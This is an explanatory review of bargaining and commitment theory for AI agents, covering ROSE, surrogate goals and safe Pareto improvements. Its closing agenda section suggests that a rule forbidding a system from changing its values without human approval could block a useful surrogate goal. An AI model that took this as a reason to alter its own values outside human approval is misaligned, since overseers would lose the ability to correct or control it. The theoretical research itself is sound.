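The Nash solution equalises the players' gains over disagreement, while ROSE equalises how far each falls short of her best payoff. Suppose the players can choose any of the outcomes (2, 10), (6, 8), (8, 6) and (10, 2), or a lottery between them, and each get 0 if they disagree. The Nash solution is (7, 7). If disagreement instead gave player 1 −100, the Nash solution would move to (2, 10), but the ROSE solutions would stay the same.

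However, there are three of them: (6, 8), (7, 7) and (8, 6). Each is at least as good for both players as tossing a coin to decide who gets her favourite outcome, but the players disagree about which is best. Diffractor suggests that they bargain again over which to use, and repeat this if necessary. A commenter objected that they would never quite reach the frontier, and that a stubborn player could still threaten to ruin everything. The reply was that the amount in dispute shrinks quickly, and that a player can't stop an opponent from being stubborn but can make sure he doesn't gain from it.

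Disagreement affects ROSE only by limiting how much each player can demand. Similarly, in Ray and Vohra's (2024) solution, threats by coalitions limit which deals are possible but are not subtracted from the players' payoffs.

### Conditional threats and the price of bread

Threat resistance covers only harm that doesn't depend on what the victim does. In the example with options X and Y, suppose Alice can set an alarm that costs Bob $4 if he chooses X and nothing if he chooses Y. If Alice has the initiative, she sets the alarm and Bob chooses Y without any payment, so she gets 10. If Bob has the initiative, she still gets 9. Her ROSE value therefore rises to 9.5, and his falls to 3.5.

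An alarm that cost Bob $1,000 would gain her nothing more. Conditional threats can therefore still benefit the person making them under ROSE, but the gain stops growing once the threatened harm is large enough. Diffractor later reported finding another solution that provably avoids this problem, but said it still needed a lot of work.

A commenter raised a different objection. Bob has baked a loaf of bread, which he can give to Alice or throw away. Neither option earns him anything by itself, so his ROSE value is zero, and Alice pays him one cent. If the loaf is worth $4 to her, CoCo would give him $2.

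The commenter suggested that Bob could phone Alice before baking. If the ingredients cost $1 and Alice was certain to want the bread, she would commit to paying $1.01. If the chance was only 50 per cent, she could promise to pay $2.02 if she wanted it. If Alice was updateless, she would keep this promise after the bread was baked, but Bob would still make an average profit of only one cent.

The price also depends on which moves the game includes. If Bob can commit to withholding the bread unless Alice pays a certain price, whoever has the initiative can take the whole $4, so each gets $2 on average. ROSE also gives each player $5 in the Ultimatum Game if the Responder can commit to a rule for refusing offers. Choosing which moves to include under ROSE is therefore much like choosing the baseline earlier, which determined whether refusing to trade counted as a threat.

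Kalai and Kalai's axioms describe what an arbitrator would want from a solution, and Diffractor's also describe a desirable outcome. Nobody has derived either solution from how LDT agents choose policies, and Diffractor lists this as an open question for ROSE. An agent could use the ROSE value as its fair point and protect it with the acceptance rule, but another agent could do the same with the CoCo value. In the example with X and Y, Alice might think Bob deserves only $4, while he thinks she deserves only $4.50. If each held the other to that amount, they would waste $4.50 of the $13.

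## Reducing the damage when bargaining fails

Players who disagree about what is fair and refuse offers they consider unfair will sometimes fail to reach a deal. Several researchers have looked for ways to make these failures less harmful without resolving the disagreement about fairness.

### Giving threats a harmless target

One idea is for an agent to change what threateners target. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but wants even more to stay alive, so someone could extort money by threatening to kill her. Before that happens, she changes her goals so that she also hates platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm across. A threatener can now say he will make such a sphere, and she takes this as seriously as a threat to her life. If she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, he makes a sphere and she survives. Baumann credits Oesterheld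 with the idea of such a surrogate goal.

A surrogate goal doesn't stop the target from paying, but it reduces the harm from threats that are carried out, which can be most of the loss. In the earlier example of a button that costs the threatener $500 to press, a target who pays the $1,000 demand a third of the time loses $7,000 on average. If making a sphere cost the threatener slightly less than $500, and the target responded to both threats in the same way, the threatener would threaten to make the sphere instead, and the target's average loss in money would fall to about $333.

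In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni states the condition for this precisely. The target must be as likely to give in to the surrogate threat as to a real threat that would be very slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. The threatener then prefers the surrogate threat but has almost no reason to demand more.

Baumann describes several practical difficulties:

- The new goal must not interfere with the old ones. Alice could choose something that almost never occurs, or care about spheres only when someone makes them as a threat. The second option requires her to distinguish threats from trades.
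- Threatening her should become neither more nor less attractive. If it becomes easier, she will face more extortion. If it becomes harder, threateners may punish her for changing her goals, and they would aim the punishment at her original goals.
- Threateners must believe that she has changed. Once she has, she would rather keep the new goal secret, so it is easier to announce the change beforehand.

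Yudkowsky objected that the changed agent would want to change again. It now really hates the sphere, so it has a reason to adopt another surrogate goal to protect the first, or to drop the first. Baumann replied that the agent could also commit to keeping its new goals. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, because it could follow a policy of responding to threats to make spheres as if it cared about spheres.

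### A less destructive version of the same game

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, apply a similar idea to both sides at once. Two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. A commission can send an army or only the country's leader. If both send armies, the payoffs are:

| | Other demands | Other refrains |
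|---|---|---|
| Demand | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country sends an army, the payoffs are the same, except that conflicting demands give each country 1 because no war follows. But if only one sends an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Both commissions therefore send armies by default.

The countries can instead tell their commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were worth −5 to each side. The commissions then face the same numbers as in the table, so they should make the same choices as they would have with armies. If both would have demanded the desert, each country now gets 1 instead of −5. In every other case, the countries get what they would have got anyway.

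Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change like this a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if every player is certain to do at least as well as in the original game, however the delegates would have played it. Their argument assumes that the delegates ignore any option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The countries can then accept the change without estimating the chance of war or agreeing on who deserves the desert. By contrast, a country that expects the other to back down would reject an agreement to toss a coin for the desert.

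Each country must make its instruction conditional on the other's, since otherwise one of them could send an army against an unarmed opponent. In some games, though, a change by one player is enough. In the longer journal version of the paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource, which one manages and the other is tempted to steal. If the second robot's owner commits her robot not to steal, the first doesn't have to waste effort guarding the resource. She also has to adjust her robot's goals so that this commitment doesn't affect which of two projects the robots choose.

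The idea also applies to someone who decides which game other people will play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of choosing whether two people play Chicken or receive $5 each. Which is better depends on how they would play Chicken, but for some other pairs of games the chooser can tell which is better without knowing how people would play either game.

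The countries can avoid war because they can leave their armies at home, an option their commissions would otherwise never use. Ordinary Chicken has no such option. According to *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), most earlier methods can't produce this type of improvement in games without one.

### Programs that renegotiate

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) take a different approach that changes only the outcome when bargaining fails. The setting is a program game in which each player submits the program that does best given her beliefs about what the other will submit. These beliefs may be wrong, so both players may demand too much.

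In their example, two people try to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, and slot 2 is worth 1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth nothing. If each expects the other to give way, player 1's program accepts only slot 1 and player 2's accepts only slot 2, so they don't meet.

A renegotiation program contains an ordinary bargaining program, its default, and works as follows:

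1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default.
2. It works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It compares the two programs' proposals for replacing that outcome. A proposal must leave both players at least as well off.
4. If the proposals match, it plays its part in the new outcome. Otherwise, it does what its default would have done.

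If both programs propose slot 3, the players meet and each gets 1. But the programs could propose different replacements, which would recreate the original problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce this problem by letting each program specify a set of acceptable replacements. Player 1 can accept any outcome that gives player 2 at most 1, and player 2 can accept any outcome that gives player 1 at most 1. The best outcome in both sets is slot 3. Player 1 can still get slot 1 if player 2's set includes it.

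A shared rule selects an efficient outcome from the overlap between the sets. The players have no reason to disagree about this rule, because they can adjust their sets to cancel its effects. Each set can also depend on the other program, so a player can limit her offer of slot 3 to cases where she wouldn't otherwise have got something better.

### The guarantee and its limit

In the scheduling example, each player gets 1, which is the lowest payoff she could have in any efficient outcome. The pair of these lowest payoffs is the Pareto meet minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players have no reason to prefer programs that give them less than this, under four main assumptions:

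- If the programs don't reach a new agreement, neither treats the other worse for having been willing to renegotiate.
- If a player adds fallback outcomes that give her opponent no more than his minimum, or no more than he would have got anyway, he doesn't respond by removing outcomes that she wants.
- Adding outcomes that are better for both players never makes the shared rule select something worse for either.
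- A player who expects the same payoff from two programs chooses the one that accepts more outcomes.

To see why the result holds, suppose a player adds such fallback outcomes to her set. If her opponent accepts none of them, the outcome stays the same, and if he accepts some, the new outcome is at least as good for both players. Adding them therefore never hurts either player. When both players add them, their sets overlap at an outcome that gives each at least the minimum.

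They also prove that no better guarantee follows from these assumptions, even if the players renegotiate many times and both gain in every round. Suppose one player believes that the other will almost certainly eventually accept a deal that gives her nearly her best possible payoff. She then has no reason to offer him more than slightly above his minimum. If both players believe this about each other, they make tiny concessions in each round and finish barely above their minimums.

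The guarantee can be worth a great deal or nothing at all, depending on how much worse failure is than giving in completely.

| Game | Each player's payoff if bargaining fails | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Dividing $10, when failure costs each player $4 in legal fees | −$4 | $0 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 0 | 1 |
| Chicken | −100 | −1 |

When the players divide $10, giving all of it to one player is efficient, so the other's minimum is $0, which is no better than disagreement. Renegotiation therefore doesn't help a Proposer and a Responder who insist on different fair points, except by sparing them any additional losses from a dispute.

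In Chicken, the worst efficient outcome for a driver is to swerve while the other stands firm, which gives her a payoff of −1. Renegotiation therefore replaces the certain crash with an average payoff of −1 each. The drivers could produce this average with a shared random draw that makes both swerve 99 per cent of the time and crash 1 per cent.

If the fallback had both drivers swerve every time, each would get 0. A driver facing an opponent who stands firm would then do better by standing firm too than by yielding, so nobody would have a reason to yield. DiGiovanni explains the bound by saying that a fallback creates no bad incentives if it gives the other side no more than it would get by conceding everything.

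### Whether cheaper failure leads to harder bargaining

Even when failure gives each driver −1, it no longer deters her from standing firm. If the other driver also stands firm, she gets −1, the same as she would by swerving, and if he swerves, she gets 5 instead of 0. If both drivers stand firm for this reason, they get −1 every time. Without renegotiation, drivers who tossed a coin and crashed only 2.9 per cent of the time would do about as well.

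But making failure less damaging also makes it easier to resist unfair demands. A driver who offers a coin toss and stands firm if the other refuses it now gets −1 against a driver who insists on winning, no less than if she had yielded. In the original game, she would have lost 100 by standing firm. Under Samin's version of the acceptance rule, she would now yield to a committed driver at most half the time rather than 97 per cent of the time, and she would lose nothing extra by yielding less often. The overall effect depends on whether more drivers use the fallback to make demands or to resist them.

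DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that could reassure the other side:

- **Participation independence:** an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part.

An agent could demand 60 per cent of a resource from everyone when it would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had expected no SPI. This satisfies the first condition but not the second, and it makes conflict more likely with anyone who doesn't take part in the SPI. Renegotiation programs satisfy the first condition when players submit them independently, because their demands come from the defaults. DiGiovanni says the argument for requiring the second condition is less clear, although some researchers consider it important.

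The first condition is therefore not enough to keep drivers in Chicken from choosing tougher defaults. A driver who expects to meet only renegotiating programs may choose a default that always stands firm, and if she is wrong, she risks a real crash.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach avoids this problem if the delegates make all the demands, because the delegates treat a clash of leaders as if it were as bad as war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld achieve something similar by bringing in an outsider. In Chicken, their method has the drivers write down their choices instead of acting on them. Whatever they write, one driver then swerves and the other stands firm, which gives the largest total payoff, 4. The drivers use payments to give each of them what the written choices would have produced, and the rest goes to whoever holds a security the drivers have sold.

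If both drivers write "stand firm", each must end up with −100, so the holder of the security gets 204. Suppose a buyer thinks this has a 2 per cent chance, and that otherwise exactly one driver will yield. The security is worth 4.08 to that buyer, and each driver receives 2.04 for it. If the buyer is right and the drivers are equally likely to yield, each averages 2 instead of −0.04. The drivers still lose as much as before if both stand firm, so they have the same reason to avoid it.

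This works only if the drivers can make such large payments and the sale doesn't affect their choices. The buyer must have no influence over the drivers, and they must not make other commitments before the sale or learn anything about each other from the price.

### Whether a player would adopt the change alone

A surrogate goal protects the target of a threat only if the threatener believes she has it. If he doesn't, he threatens her original goal, and Baumann argues that she is then no worse off than if she hadn't adopted the surrogate. Similarly, a renegotiation program plays its default against a program that doesn't renegotiate. Renegotiation also requires a player to verify what the other program would have done against other opponents, to tell whether its demands depend on her participation. DiGiovanni suggests that proving that an agent has a surrogate goal may be easier. *Promises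 Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards.

DiGiovanni and colleagues' proof is meant to show that each player has a reason to adopt renegotiation without first agreeing on it with the other. But Lukas Finnveden pointed out that their program offers the fallback to any opponent that renegotiates in the required way, however aggressively. In Chicken, an opponent can therefore narrow his set of acceptable outcomes in the hope of getting more, knowing that he can still fall back on −1. This casts doubt on the proof's assumption that he won't punish a player for adding the fallback.

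DiGiovanni proposes withholding the fallback from opponents who bargain harder because of it, so that they would have less to gain by doing so. He thinks the change is straightforward but has not formally confirmed that it works. He also acknowledges that opponents may respond to the mere fact that an agent uses SPIs, without examining its exact program.

Oesterheld has pointed out a separate gap in the argument for surrogate goals and delegation. An SPI improves on a particular default, but a player might prefer a third way of bargaining to both the SPI and the default. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close this gap by letting any program serve as the default.

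Players may also disagree about which SPI to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each number of actions per player from three to nine. Allowing players to pay each other made SPIs much more common and more valuable, especially when players used written choices as in the Chicken example. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on an SPI, because they let players shift gains from one player to the other.

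### The 2026 research agenda

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published DiGiovanni's agenda in April 2026, wants to prevent destructive conflicts between AI systems that can make credible commitments. DiGiovanni expects advanced systems to use SPIs by default, but worries that the systems or their developers could rule SPIs out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

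The first of the agenda's three parts is to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). The second is to study when agents would choose SPIs and to explain to AI companies how to keep that option open. This includes testing whether the 2025 results still hold when one agent commits before the other. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests that the main argument does not depend on simultaneous commitment, but this needs more careful checking.

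The third part is to prepare for AI systems to do some of the research. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, though they help with some tasks. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, participants at a February workshop stressed the need to clarify the concepts and to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. The Center's *Research* page now lists DiGiovanni's plans for the agenda in 2027.
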